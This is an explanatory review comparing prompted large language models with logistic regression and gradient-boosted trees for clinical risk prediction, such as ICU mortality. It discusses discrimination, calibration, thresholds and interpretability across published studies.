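# Interpretability and computing cost of large language models in medical prediction, compared with classical models

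## Clinical prediction and the models compared

A clinical prediction model estimates the chance of a health outcome for one patient from data known at a stated time. The outcome may be a condition that is already present, in a diagnostic model, or a later event, in a prognostic model. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), which sets out reporting rules for this research, lists familiar examples, including the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease, FRAX for fractures and EuroSCORE II for heart surgery. Researchers publish thousands of such models a year. Doctors use them mainly to decide who needs further tests, closer monitoring or treatment.

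Many clinical prediction models are classical models: logistic regression, a decision tree, or an ensemble of many trees. A computer fits them to the records of past patients with known outcomes. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a passage one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Anyone who can type a patient's details into it can ask for that patient's risk. This is prompted prediction, and it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But nobody can reliably see why the language model gave its answer, and each answer takes far more computing than a classical model needs.

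### A patient enters intensive care

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman arrives in the intensive care unit (ICU) with pneumonia that has turned into sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She is on a ventilator, and her blood lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen, is 4 mmol/L. The task is to predict whether she will die before leaving the hospital.

Intensive care doctors have used formulas to predict patient outcomes for more than forty years. Liberski, Czajka and colleagues (2026), in *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care*, trace the APACHE score to 1981. Its second version combines the worst readings of 12 physiological measurements from the first 24 hours with age and chronic illness. The current versions of two rival scores, SAPS and MPM, can use information available within an hour of admission, according to *What every intensivist should know about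 prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality*. A model that receives a full day of laboratory results has an easier task than one that receives only the first hour's, but its prediction comes too late for decisions made at admission. A fair comparison therefore gives both models the same data up to the same time.

The treating team uses the predicted risk of death to plan care, the family uses it to form realistic expectations, and managers compare the deaths in a unit with the number the model predicted. Specialists disagree about using it for individual patients. Moralez, Amado and colleagues (2025), in *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems*, would keep ICU scores for populations and rule them out for triage and for setting one patient's goals of care. Liberski and colleagues, who are slightly less restrictive, think a high score may prompt an earlier conversation about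 goals of care or inform a time-limited trial (treatment for an agreed period, then a review), but does not by itself justify withholding treatment. One reason is that about one in ten patients with an accurate 90% risk of death will survive, and the score cannot identify which ones. Suppose the team wants the risk only to decide whether to hold that early conversation with the patient and her family on the first day.

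### How classical models learn from records

Training starts from a table of labelled records, with one row per past patient, a column for each predictor (age, lactate, ventilation) and a final column for death or survival. In intensive care, as Liberski and colleagues point out, doctors sometimes withdraw life support because the prognosis seems hopeless, and the death that follows then appears to confirm the prognosis. A model fitted to such records therefore reflects doctors' decisions as well as how patients fare. Testing a language model on the same records has the same problem.

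Logistic regression gives each predictor a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the logarithm of the odds of death, with p as the probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the patient's values and the b's are the weights, or coefficients. The software picks the coefficients that make the deaths and survivals in the table as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose it picks a starting value of −6.0, plus 0.04 for each year of age, 0.3 for each mmol/L of lactate and 0.6 for ventilation. The patient's sum is −6.0 + 2.8 + 1.2 + 0.6 = −1.4, which converts to odds of about 1 to 4 and a risk of 20%. Each additional mmol/L of lactate multiplies the odds of death by e to the power 0.3, or about 1.35, if the other values stay the same. The same equation can be used for other outcomes. *Development and validation of dual-time-window readmission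 prediction models* applies it to patients who return to hospital within 15 or 30 days.

Gradient-boosted trees estimate a patient's risk by starting with a rough estimate and repeatedly correcting it. *Gradient boosting machines, a tutorial* (Natekin and Knoll, 2013) explains the general method, and *XGBoost* (2016) introduced one of the most widely used programs for it. If 10% of the past patients died, the program can begin by giving everyone a risk of 10%. The error is then 0.9 (1 minus 0.1) for each patient who died and −0.1 (0 minus 0.1) for each survivor. Next, the program builds a small decision tree that sorts the patients into groups with similar errors, using a short series of yes-or-no questions such as whether lactate is above 3.

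Take a group of 100 patients in which 30 died. The errors add up to 30 × 0.9 − 70 × 0.1 = 20, and dividing by 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 gives a correction of about 2.2 on the log-odds scale. Programs usually apply only a fraction of the correction, to avoid chasing accidents in the data. A tenth of it lifts the group's risk from 10% to about 12%. Another tree then works on the errors that remain, often for hundreds of rounds, and the final risk comes from the sum of all the corrections. (A random forest, the other common ensemble, grows its trees independently and averages them.)

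Trees pick up combinations that the plain equation misses, such as a high lactate mattering more in older patients than in younger ones. They are also harder to interpret than four coefficients, which a person can follow on paper. A model of several hundred trees usually needs a separate method to explain its predictions, such as SHAP, which divides each prediction among the predictors.

### How a language model arrives at a risk

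A language model needs the patient's data as text. Structured data, meaning coded fields such as laboratory values and diagnoses, must be written out, for example as "Age: 70, Lactic acid: 4.0 mmol/L". In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) supplied the fields in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled values, and marked missing values with a question mark or −1. Clinicians' free-text notes can be entered unchanged, whereas a classical model can use them only after a separate step converts them to numbers.

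The prompt also has to state the task. The template in *Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models*, by Markus and Seinen, defines the patient group, the outcome and the period at risk, lists the patient's age, sex, diagnoses and drugs, and asks for a probability between 0.00 and 1.00 with one short sentence of reasoning. The reply has to follow a fixed JSON layout so that code can extract the probability. The sentence of reasoning is a self-explanation, which may not describe what actually produced the probability.

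In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) calculate a probability from the language model's token probabilities instead of asking the model to state one. Their sepsis prompt permits only two replies, "survives" or "dies". The model computes a probability for every token it might write next, and the code reads the logarithm of that probability for the reply the model wrote. If the reply is "survives" with a log probability of −0.105, the probability of survival is e^(−0.105), or 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for death.

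The language model's two kinds of number are easy to confuse. A written "0.20" is generated like any other text, while the 0.10 reflects the probability the model assigned to a word. The logistic regression's 20% comes from a formula fitted to deaths among the hospital's own patients, but neither of the language model's numbers was produced this way.

Developers use language models for prediction in four ways:

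| Use | What the developer supplies | What training changes | Source of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | An instruction and the new patient's record | Nothing | The language model's reply |
| Few-shot prompting | The same, plus solved patient cases in the prompt (in-context examples) | Nothing | The language model's reply |
| Fine-tuning | Labelled records for further training | The language model's own weights | The retrained language model |
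| Embeddings | Labelled records, each of which the language model converts into a list of numbers (an embedding) | A separate classifier | The classifier |

Few-shot prompting requires choosing which examples to include. Bigan and Dufour put their whole training set, between 10 and 50 patients, into every prompt, because fine-tuning on so few would be difficult. Brown and colleagues look up five past patients who resemble the new one. Either way, the extra cases make the prompt longer and more expensive. Fine-tuning and embeddings need labelled records for training, just as classical models do, so a hospital that chooses them loses the main convenience of prompting. With embeddings, the last step may be an ordinary logistic regression, but its inputs are numbers with no clinical name.

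### What makes a predicted risk good

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains AUROC by pairing every patient who had the outcome with every patient who did not. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the outcome. For example, if two patients died, with predicted risks of 60% and 25%, and three survived, with predicted risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, there are six pairs. The model ranks five correctly and gets one wrong, because it gave 25% to a patient who died and 30% to one who survived. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

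AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by risk. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it at 0.83, but a patient with a predicted risk of 60% would now appear to be at 0.6%. The predictions would no longer be calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk of death should die. If 40 die, the predicted risk is half the true risk. Calibration has to be checked across the whole range of predictions. Moralez and colleagues discuss a unit where 35% of patients died against a predicted 30%, a ratio of 1.17. This ratio can alert a manager to a problem, but even a ratio of exactly 1 could hide predicted risks that are too high for the mildest cases and too low for the most severe.

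The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. For the five patients above, the squared differences are 0.16, 0.56, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, which average 0.17. Lower is better, but what counts as a good score depends on how common the outcome is. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives reference points. Predicting 50% for every patient scores 0.25. If 10% of patients have the outcome, predicting 10% for everyone scores 0.09, even though it does not distinguish between patients.

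A low Brier score does not prove good calibration either. If every patient's true risk is 10% and the model always predicts 20%, the expected score under Hoessly's formula is 0.10, only 0.01 higher than if the model had predicted the true risk. Brown and colleagues read the Brier score as a measure of calibration, which is one of the misconceptions Hoessly lists.

The team acts only when the predicted risk is at or above a decision threshold. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) calculates it by dividing the harm of a false positive by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a true positive. In its example of suspected ovarian cancer, the harm is 5 and the benefit is 80, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

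For the patient in intensive care, the team might judge that a timely conversation before a death does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9) = 10%, so the team would accept up to nine needless conversations for each timely one, and a patient with a predicted risk of 20% is above the threshold. If the team put the ratio at two, the threshold would be 33%, and she would be below it with the same predicted risk. Good ranking can't make up for poor calibration, because a model that gave her a risk of 5% would keep her below the 10% threshold even if it ranked every patient correctly.

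### The argument against prompted prediction

The case against asking a language model for this patient's risk has five premises.

1. Where a classical model is applicable, with enough labelled records to train it, a language model predicts no better.
2. The probabilities that a language model states are not usable risks.
3. People can inspect classical models and cannot inspect language models.
4. Decision support, meaning software that advises clinicians on individual patients, needs such inspection.
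5. A language model costs far more per prediction.

Brown and colleagues argue for the claims about accuracy and probabilities. They also call closed commercial models black boxes that outsiders can access only by sending prompts and reading the replies.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. A language model might rank patients by risk better than any classical model and still give risks twice as high as they should be. It might also rank them no better but, after some correction against local outcomes, give risks that a doctor could use. How much easier a classical model is to inspect than a language model depends on the classical model, since four coefficients are easier to inspect than several hundred trees. Whether decision support needs to be inspectable depends on what clinicians and regulators ought to demand, which accuracy tables cannot settle. Someone who trusts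 thorough testing more than explanations will say it does not. Cost depends on prices and on which expenses are counted, because a hospital that prompts a ready-made model avoids the work of building its own.

The argument also does not need all five at once. A language model that predicts no better than a classical model and costs far more to run is a poor choice, even if it is transparent. If its probabilities are unusable, it is unsuitable for decisions that depend on a threshold, though it may still be suitable for sorting patients by urgency. Opacity matters only if decision support requires inspection, in which case it rules out even a language model that is cheap to run, well calibrated and more accurate than every classical model.

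## How accurately each kind of model predicts

Premise 1 is that a language model predicts no better than a classical model when a hospital has enough labelled records to train one. Whether this is true depends on the data. With structured data from thousands of patients, prompted language models have been less accurate than classical models in almost every comparison. With clinical notes, they are about as accurate as a classical model trained on several hundred records, and with only 10 or 20 labelled patients they are usually more accurate.

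### Structured data from thousands of patients

Brown and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted whether patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would leave the hospital within 24 hours. They also tested predictions of whether emergency patients would go to intensive care within 24 hours, using MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from a Boston hospital that researchers can obtain on request. The classical model used boosted trees with default settings. The language models made predictions for 1,500 randomly chosen patients per task.

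| Model | AUROC, discharge | Brier score, discharge | AUROC, intensive care | Brier score, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |

The tree-based models beat GPT-4 by more than 0.2 in AUROC on both tasks. Adding data from five similar past patients to the prompt raised GPT-4's AUROC by only about 0.01.

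The Brier scores are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 ranked the emergency patients barely better than chance, yet its Brier score of 0.060 is far better than GPT-4's 0.219. This is probably because few emergency patients go to intensive care, so a model can score well by predicting a low risk for nearly everyone.

The discharge task may also have put a language model at a disadvantage. Many of its predictors came from audit logs, which record what staff do in the electronic record, and medical texts contain little about how that activity relates to discharge the next day. But GPT-4 did no better on the intensive care task, which used vital signs, a subject medical texts cover at length.

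Results were similar for predicting death from COVID-19. *Large language models versus classical machine learning performance in COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani et al., 2025) compared seven classical models with eight language models on the records of 9,134 patients from four hospitals. It reports the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted deaths that happened with the share of actual deaths that the model predicted. XGBoost and random forest scored highest, with 0.87 in internal validation and 0.83 in external validation, which tests a model on patients from elsewhere. GPT-4, the best of the prompted language models, scored 0.43.

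Part of that gap may come from the cutoff between yes and no, which affects the F1 score, rather than from poor ranking. Mistral-7b, a small open model, identified only 1% of the deaths with prompting alone. After fine-tuning on labelled patient data, it identified 79%, and its F1 score in external validation was 0.74.

Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, compared more models on more outcomes. They tested 15 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, on seven outcomes in intensive care patients. The classical models learned from 6,600 patients, and both kinds of model then predicted for the same 600. These are the AUROCs for five of the outcomes in MIMIC-III, an older collection from the same Boston hospital:

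| Outcome | Single decision tree | Logistic regression | Best tree ensemble | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Hospital stay over 14 days | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

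No language model had a higher AUROC than the best classical model on any of the seven outcomes. Logistic regression did about as well as the tree ensembles on most of them, so a hospital that wants an interpretable model would often lose little accuracy by choosing it. The single decision tree did worse than the best language model on four of the five outcomes in the table. Pruning might improve it, because Wang and colleagues ran every classical model with default settings, which usually let a single tree grow until it fits noise in its training data.

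Most of the language models had AUROCs below 0.5 on readmission, so they tended to give slightly higher risks to patients who were not readmitted. Deaths in the hospital may explain this, since Wang and colleagues do not list them among their exclusions. If those patients stayed in the data, a model that rates sicker patients as more likely to return would give its highest risks to people who had died. A classical model would learn from the labels that such patients are not readmitted. In *ClinicalBench* (2024), an earlier comparison, readmission was also much harder to predict than death, and even XGBoost had an AUROC of only 0.69 for readmission, compared with 0.96 for death.

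Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, looked for the cause of such failures. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables of labelled rows and asked it to classify new ones without tools, so it could not write a program to fit a logistic regression. Neither rounding the numbers nor asking for fewer predictions at a time made a difference. The model could read the table well enough to find and copy the answer when the researchers hid it in one column among as many as 60 others.

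The number of columns did affect accuracy. Garnelo and Czarnecki varied this number using random projections, which blend the original columns into a chosen number of new ones while roughly preserving their information. As the number of columns increased, the accuracy of eight classical methods held steady or improved, while Claude's fell. From about 16 columns on, Claude did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class.

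A patient in *REACT-LLM* has more than 260 values. The comparison is not exact, because a language model can apply medical knowledge from its training text to "lactate 4.0 mmol/L" but not to a blended column, which has no meaning. This knowledge may explain why the language models in *REACT-LLM* ranked deaths fairly well, since medical texts describe the warning signs at length, but did poorly on readmission, which depends more on how a particular hospital works.

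The gap narrows when part of the language model system is trained on labelled patients, as Mistral-7b was. *CPLLM* (Ben Shoham and Rappoport, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on patients' diagnosis histories. The fine-tuned model reached an AUROC of 0.764 for respiratory failure, against 0.747 for logistic regression. It scored 0.785 against 0.775 for acute kidney failure, and the two models tied at 0.830 for chronic kidney disease. These are small gains over a logistic regression that used only which diagnoses a patient had, not their order.

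In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) also trained on labels, using EHRSHOT, a public benchmark of hospital records. In their pipeline, a language model writes a short summary of the patient's record, and a smaller text classifier, trained on labelled patients, predicts from the summary. For the classical comparison, they counted each patient's diagnoses and drugs in 388 categories, once for the past year and once for all earlier years, and passed the counts to boosted trees or to TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables.

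In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, count-based models had the higher AUROC on five of eight outcomes and the LLM pipeline on three when using each patient's earliest hospital visit. When using the latest visit, count-based models did best on four of seven outcomes, the pipeline on two, and a network pretrained on medical codes on one. The workshop abstract, which covers only four outcomes, refers to the "superiority" of counting, while the full paper, which covers eight, describes the wins as largely split. These results provide little evidence about prompted prediction, because the pipeline's final classifier was trained on the hospital's own outcomes.

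Premise 1 therefore holds for prompted prediction from structured data. The classical models predicted more accurately than the prompted language models at several hospitals and for very different outcomes, often with untuned settings.

### Clinical notes

Notes contain information that is often missing from coded fields, such as how frail a patient looks or what the doctor suspects. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 large language models with five older, smaller BERT-type models, which developers usually fine-tune for each task. In one test, similar to the case of the 70-year-old woman with sepsis, the models read the notes that doctors and nurses wrote in the first 24 hours after admission and predicted whether the patient would die in the hospital.

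DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, reached an AUROC of 0.908 without seeing any solved cases, and GPT-5 reached 0.898. GatorTron, the strongest of the fine-tuned BERT-type models, reached 0.880, even though its pretraining data included notes from the same hospital collection.

DeepSeek-R1's lead of 0.028 is not secure, because few patients in the test set died. Of the 200 patients, 20 died, which makes 20 × 180 = 3,600 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The lead amounts to about 100 of those pairs. Each patient who died is in 180 pairs, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower a model's score by 0.05.

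The fine-tuned models also processed only the first 512 tokens of each patient's notes, a few hundred words, while the language models could process up to 8,192. GatorTron may have performed worse because the important information came after the first 512 tokens. The tests on notes included no classical models, so the result is only indirect evidence about premise 1.

Zhu and colleagues also tested models on discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, when the outcome is already known. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached an AUROC of 0.979 for death in the hospital. The researchers deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased", but a summary can still describe a patient's last hours without them. They acknowledge that the summaries leak the outcome and call the task document classification. The AUROC therefore doesn't measure how well the model would predict death on the first day of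 a stay.

Predicting readmission is a fairer use of the same summaries, because doctors write them before any readmission occurs. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 0.876 for readmission within 30 days, compared with 0.825 for the best model trained on structured data. GPT-5 scored 0.863 with the summary alone, but adding the structured fields lowered its score to 0.738. With the structured fields alone, it scored 0.657. A hospital may therefore get a worse prediction by putting the whole record in the prompt than by including only the notes.

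*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a classical model, which the *ClinicRealm* tests on notes lack. The study used the discharge summaries of cancer patients who had left the hospital alive to predict death within the next 90 days, so the summaries could not reveal the outcome. Its test set was also much larger, with 5,666 records and 912 deaths.

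Zhan and colleagues trained a classical model for each of 11 cancers, each on 264 to 1,733 records. These models were logistic regressions on word counts, with more weight on words that appear in few documents. They compared them with Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, with no solved cases in the prompt. Qwen3-8B reached an average AUROC of 0.858, which was 0.014 higher than logistic regression, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.059). A larger version, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.871.

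Equal accuracy is consistent with premise 1, which is only that the language model predicts no better. But Qwen3-8B needed no labelled records, whereas the logistic regressions needed hundreds for each cancer. Equal accuracy without training is a good reason to use a language model in a hospital that has the notes but no staff to build a model from them.

The wording of the question mattered more than the choice between the two kinds of model. With the wording from an earlier study, Qwen3-8B averaged only 0.828. It predicted death for 69% of the patients, although 16% died, and got 47% of its yes-or-no answers right. With better wording and five similar patients added to the prompt, it predicted death for 18% and got 83% of its answers right.

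That apparent improvement came mainly from the model predicting death less often. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right 84% of the time. Including the five patients made the ranking worse, lowering the AUROC by 0.034 compared with the same wording without them. The F1 scores in the COVID-19 study have the same weakness, because they can't distinguish a model that ranks patients badly from one that predicts "yes" too rarely.

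When a language model only converts notes into embeddings for a trained classifier, the gains over older text methods are small or absent. *Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units* (Malhotra, Devadiga and colleagues, 2025) found no gain in predicting shock, and *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* found modest gains using the notes of US veterans.

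### Ten to fifty labelled patients

A hospital may have too few labelled records for premise 1 to apply, for example when a disease is rare or new, or when the hospital has just begun to offer a treatment.

Zhu and colleagues simulated this situation by training conventional models on 10 patients, five with the outcome and five without. The best of these models was AdaCare, a neural network designed for patient records, which predicted death in the hospital with an AUROC of 0.800 on structured records from MIMIC-IV. GPT-4o reached 0.860 with an improved prompt that included solved cases, but without those cases it reached only 0.762, below AdaCare. When trained on the full set of 8,750 patients, AdaCare reached 0.943.

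These figures come from data covering each patient's stay up to discharge or death, so they are higher than they would be for predictions made on the first day. In the study's other dataset, of 485 COVID-19 patients, CatBoost reached 0.994 after training on 10 cases, so that task is too easy to show which model is better.

Bigan and Dufour studied small samples more closely. They used three published datasets, on death from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and the subtype of acute leukemia. They drew nine separate training sets of 10, 20 or 50 patients from each dataset and tested every model on 400 other patients. The language models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

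With 10 training patients, both language models outperformed every competing model on all three datasets, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94. With 20, they still had a statistically significant lead on sepsis and stomach cancer. With 50, the conventional models performed about as well as the language models had with 10.

The comparison included two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL. Developers train such models in advance on a huge number of artificial tables, which teaches them how columns of numbers tend to predict an outcome. A hospital then gives one of these models a table of labelled patients and a new patient's data, and it returns a probability in one pass, with no further training. This resembles few-shot prompting, but the model processes numbers directly rather than as text and has no information about what the columns mean.

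That missing knowledge seems to explain the result. When Bigan and Dufour replaced names such as "lactic acid" with codes such as "C11", rescaled the values and removed every mention of medicine, the language models' lead disappeared. In another test, they kept the values but attached the wrong names. Accuracy fell for sepsis and leukemia but hardly changed for stomach cancer, where values such as "T2" are recognizable as a tumor's stage even under the wrong name.

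A sepsis training set of 10 patients contained only one or two deaths, too few for any statistical method to learn much about death, but a language model has already been trained on text about sepsis. The choice of training patients also affected the language models far less than the conventional ones, which suggests that the language models relied mostly on their earlier training.

Showing a model solved cases had inconsistent effects on its accuracy. It raised GPT-4o's AUROC by about 0.10 in *ClinicRealm* and GPT-4's by 0.01 in Brown and colleagues' study, but lowered Qwen3-8B's in the cancer study. Zhan and colleagues also shuffled the outcomes among the five example patients, so that some survivors were labelled as deaths and vice versa, and the AUROC did not fall. Shuffling changed nothing for almost half of the test records, because all five examples had the same outcome, but the result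 still provides no evidence that the model was learning from the link between a patient's notes and their outcome.

Bigan and Dufour both work for TinyPred, a Paris company that presumably has a commercial interest in prediction from small datasets, so an independent replication would be useful. They point out that they could measure accuracy only because they had another 400 patients to test on, and that a hospital with only 20 labelled patients has almost no way to find out whether the language model works on its own population.

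Hospitals usually have enough records of common outcomes to train a classical model. An intensive care unit that has treated thousands of patients, for example, has many records of both deaths and survivals. For the 70-year-old woman's structured data, a classical model predicts more accurately than a large language model.

### Memorized data, weak opponents and older models

A language model's training data may include a public dataset and its labels. To test for this, Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every row of one class from the labelled examples and then had each model classify the removed rows. A model that learns only from the examples can't give a label that is missing from them, and all eight classical methods scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the labels almost perfectly for two well-known datasets, one on iris flowers and one on breast cancer.

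Those two tables appear in many tutorials, so language models may have been trained on them. Researchers must sign an agreement before downloading the MIMIC records, but outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model was trained on those too. Bigan and Dufour avoided this problem by choosing datasets published after their models' training data ended.

Testing on private hospital data is another way to guard against memorization. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) used records and brain scans from a Japanese hospital. GPT-5 scored 0.85, the same as a model trained on 352 patients, so memorization probably doesn't explain all of the language models' good results.

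The case for classical models on structured data is stronger than the case for language models on notes. Memorization could only have helped the language models, so it can't explain why they lost on structured data. Wang and colleagues also left the classical models untuned, and these still won. In the *ClinicRealm* tests on notes, the losing models were handicapped by a limit of 512 tokens.

The age of the language models is a more serious objection to premise 1. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The COVID-19 study appeared in a journal in 2025, but its first version, *Large Language Models versus Classical Machine Learning*, dates from September 2024. Zhu and colleagues ran their language models in April and September 2025. Bigan and Dufour ran theirs in January 2026 but used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

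Newer results don't settle the matter. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on wide tables whose columns had no meaning. A November 2026 study by Zhan and colleagues tested only small open models. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 study of brain hemorrhage, GPT-5.3 Instant ranked patients only moderately well. None of these studies includes the strongest models on sale in December 2026.

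In *REACT-LLM*, GPT-4o scored 0.82 at predicting death in the hospital, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model, scored 0.87, close to logistic regression's 0.91. A stronger model could plausibly close that gap. For readmission, the newer and larger models did no better than the small ones, and nearly all scored at or below chance. If readmission depends on local habits that textbooks don't record, a more capable model will still need the hospital's own data to predict it.

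## Whether a prompted probability is a usable risk estimate

Premise 2 is that the probabilities a language model states are not usable as risk estimates. A high AUROC can't refute this, because a model can rank patients well and still estimate risks that are too high or too low.

Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a small open model that computes a risk from its token probabilities without writing any text. Using data up to 24 hours after admission, the model predicted death in the hospital with an AUROC of 0.926. XGBoost, trained on at most 1,000 labelled admissions, reached 0.902, and the difference could be due to chance. MedJev's average predicted risk was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. With an average that high, at least 23 of every 100 patients must have had a predicted risk above a 10% threshold.

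The study measures this problem with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed rate in each bin, giving more weight to bins with more patients. MedJev's ECE for death was 0.286, which equals the difference between its average predicted risk (0.312) and the observed death rate (0.026). These two figures match only if the errors have the same direction in every bin, so the model overestimated risk across the whole range, from the patients it rated lowest to those it rated highest.

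MedJev's developers adapted it on notes from MIMIC-IV, which also supplied the test patients, so its AUROC may be inflated. The adaptation doesn't explain the poor calibration, because the general-purpose model it was built on, Qwen3.5-9B, had an even higher ECE of 0.426.

### Trained, written and token-based numbers

A classical model's risk estimates are based on recorded outcomes in the local patients used to fit it. In a plain logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood, the average predicted risk in the training data equals the share of those patients who died. The estimates can still become too high or too low later, for example if the model is used at a hospital with a lower death rate.

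When a language model writes a probability of death, no step in the process compares that number with how many such patients die. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected the probabilities that two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B, wrote for 3,228 intensive care patients. Seven values made up 75% of the estimates from gpt-oss-120b and 87% of those from Qwen3-14B. The estimates cannot rank patients who share a value, and moving the decision threshold past the most common value would change the decision for more than 1,000 patients.

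Token-based probabilities are finer-grained than written ones. For the same patients, gpt-oss-120b produced 1,375 different token-based values and 55 written ones. Jang and colleagues also cite a 2024 comparison of six open models on five medical datasets, in which Gu and colleagues found that token-based probabilities had better discrimination than written ones.

A token probability measures how likely the model is to produce a particular next word, which can differ from the patient's risk. The difference is greatest when the model reasons before it answers. With reasoning switched on, gpt-oss-120b gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.9998 for every patient. In 72% of cases, the reasoning had already ended with a verdict, such as "this patient is likely to die", so the next word was almost certain. A hospital that asks for reasons first, hoping to see how the model reached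 its answer, therefore loses most of the information in the token-based risk.

Jang and colleagues prompted the models to weigh the evidence for survival and for death. With each risk estimated as the share of ten answers that predicted death, the expected calibration error of gpt-oss-120b fell only from 0.236 to 0.205. They got much better calibration by training a model to write a separate case for each outcome and then answer without writing a verdict first. This method is fine-tuning rather than prompting, and it needs labelled records.

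Extreme probabilities also occur without any reasoning. The models in Bigan and Dufour's study replied only with the name of the outcome, and their token probabilities still clustered near 0 and 1.

Results on medical exam questions are more favorable. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports better Brier scores for token probabilities than for stated confidence in every model, although GPT-4o's scores were close, at 0.09 and 0.10. Token probabilities and stated confidence were used here to estimate whether an answer is correct, and good calibration on that task doesn't carry over to predicting patient outcomes. MedJev's ECE was between 0.03 and 0.07 on four sets of exam questions and diagnostic cases, but between 0.08 and 0.29 on five patient outcomes. An exam question is supposed to contain everything needed to answer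 it, whereas a patient's record doesn't include how often similar patients die in that hospital.

### A fixed threshold in 435 patients with brain hemorrhage

*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* applied the same threshold to GPT-5.3 Instant and XGBoost. The researchers trained XGBoost on the records of 1,016 of 1,451 intensive care patients from three hospitals and used the other 435, of whom 86 died, as the test set. GPT-5.3 Instant received the same 18 admission variables as XGBoost, including pupil reflexes and coma scores, and wrote a probability of death for each patient. The researchers tried zero-shot and few-shot prompts, each with and without an instruction to reason step by step (chain of thought).

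The reported rates at a threshold of 0.5 convert to roughly these numbers of patients:

| Model or prompt | AUROC | Deaths flagged (of 86) | Survivors flagged (of 349) | Flagged patients who died | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 50 | 17 | 75% | 0.16 |
| Zero-shot | 0.874 | 83 | 154 | 35% | 0.86 |
| Few-shot | 0.861 | 85 | 216 | 28% | 0.86 |
| Chain of thought | 0.868 | 77 | 123 | 39% | 0.88 |
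| Few-shot with chain of thought | 0.864 | 77 | 115 | 40% | 0.74 |

The best threshold here is the one with the highest Youden index, which is the share of deaths flagged plus the share of survivors not flagged, minus 1.

Zero-shot prompting flagged nine times as many survivors as XGBoost, although its AUROC was only 0.039 lower. Most of the difference in flagged survivors comes from the scale of the probabilities. With each model at its own best threshold, XGBoost flagged 71 deaths and 60 survivors, and zero-shot prompting flagged 65 deaths and 84 survivors. The remaining gap reflects prompting's poorer ranking of patients. But finding those thresholds requires patients with known outcomes, which prompting was supposed to make unnecessary.

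At a threshold of 0.5, XGBoost missed 36 of the 86 deaths, which would not suit every team. A team planning early conversations about goals of care would choose a much lower threshold.

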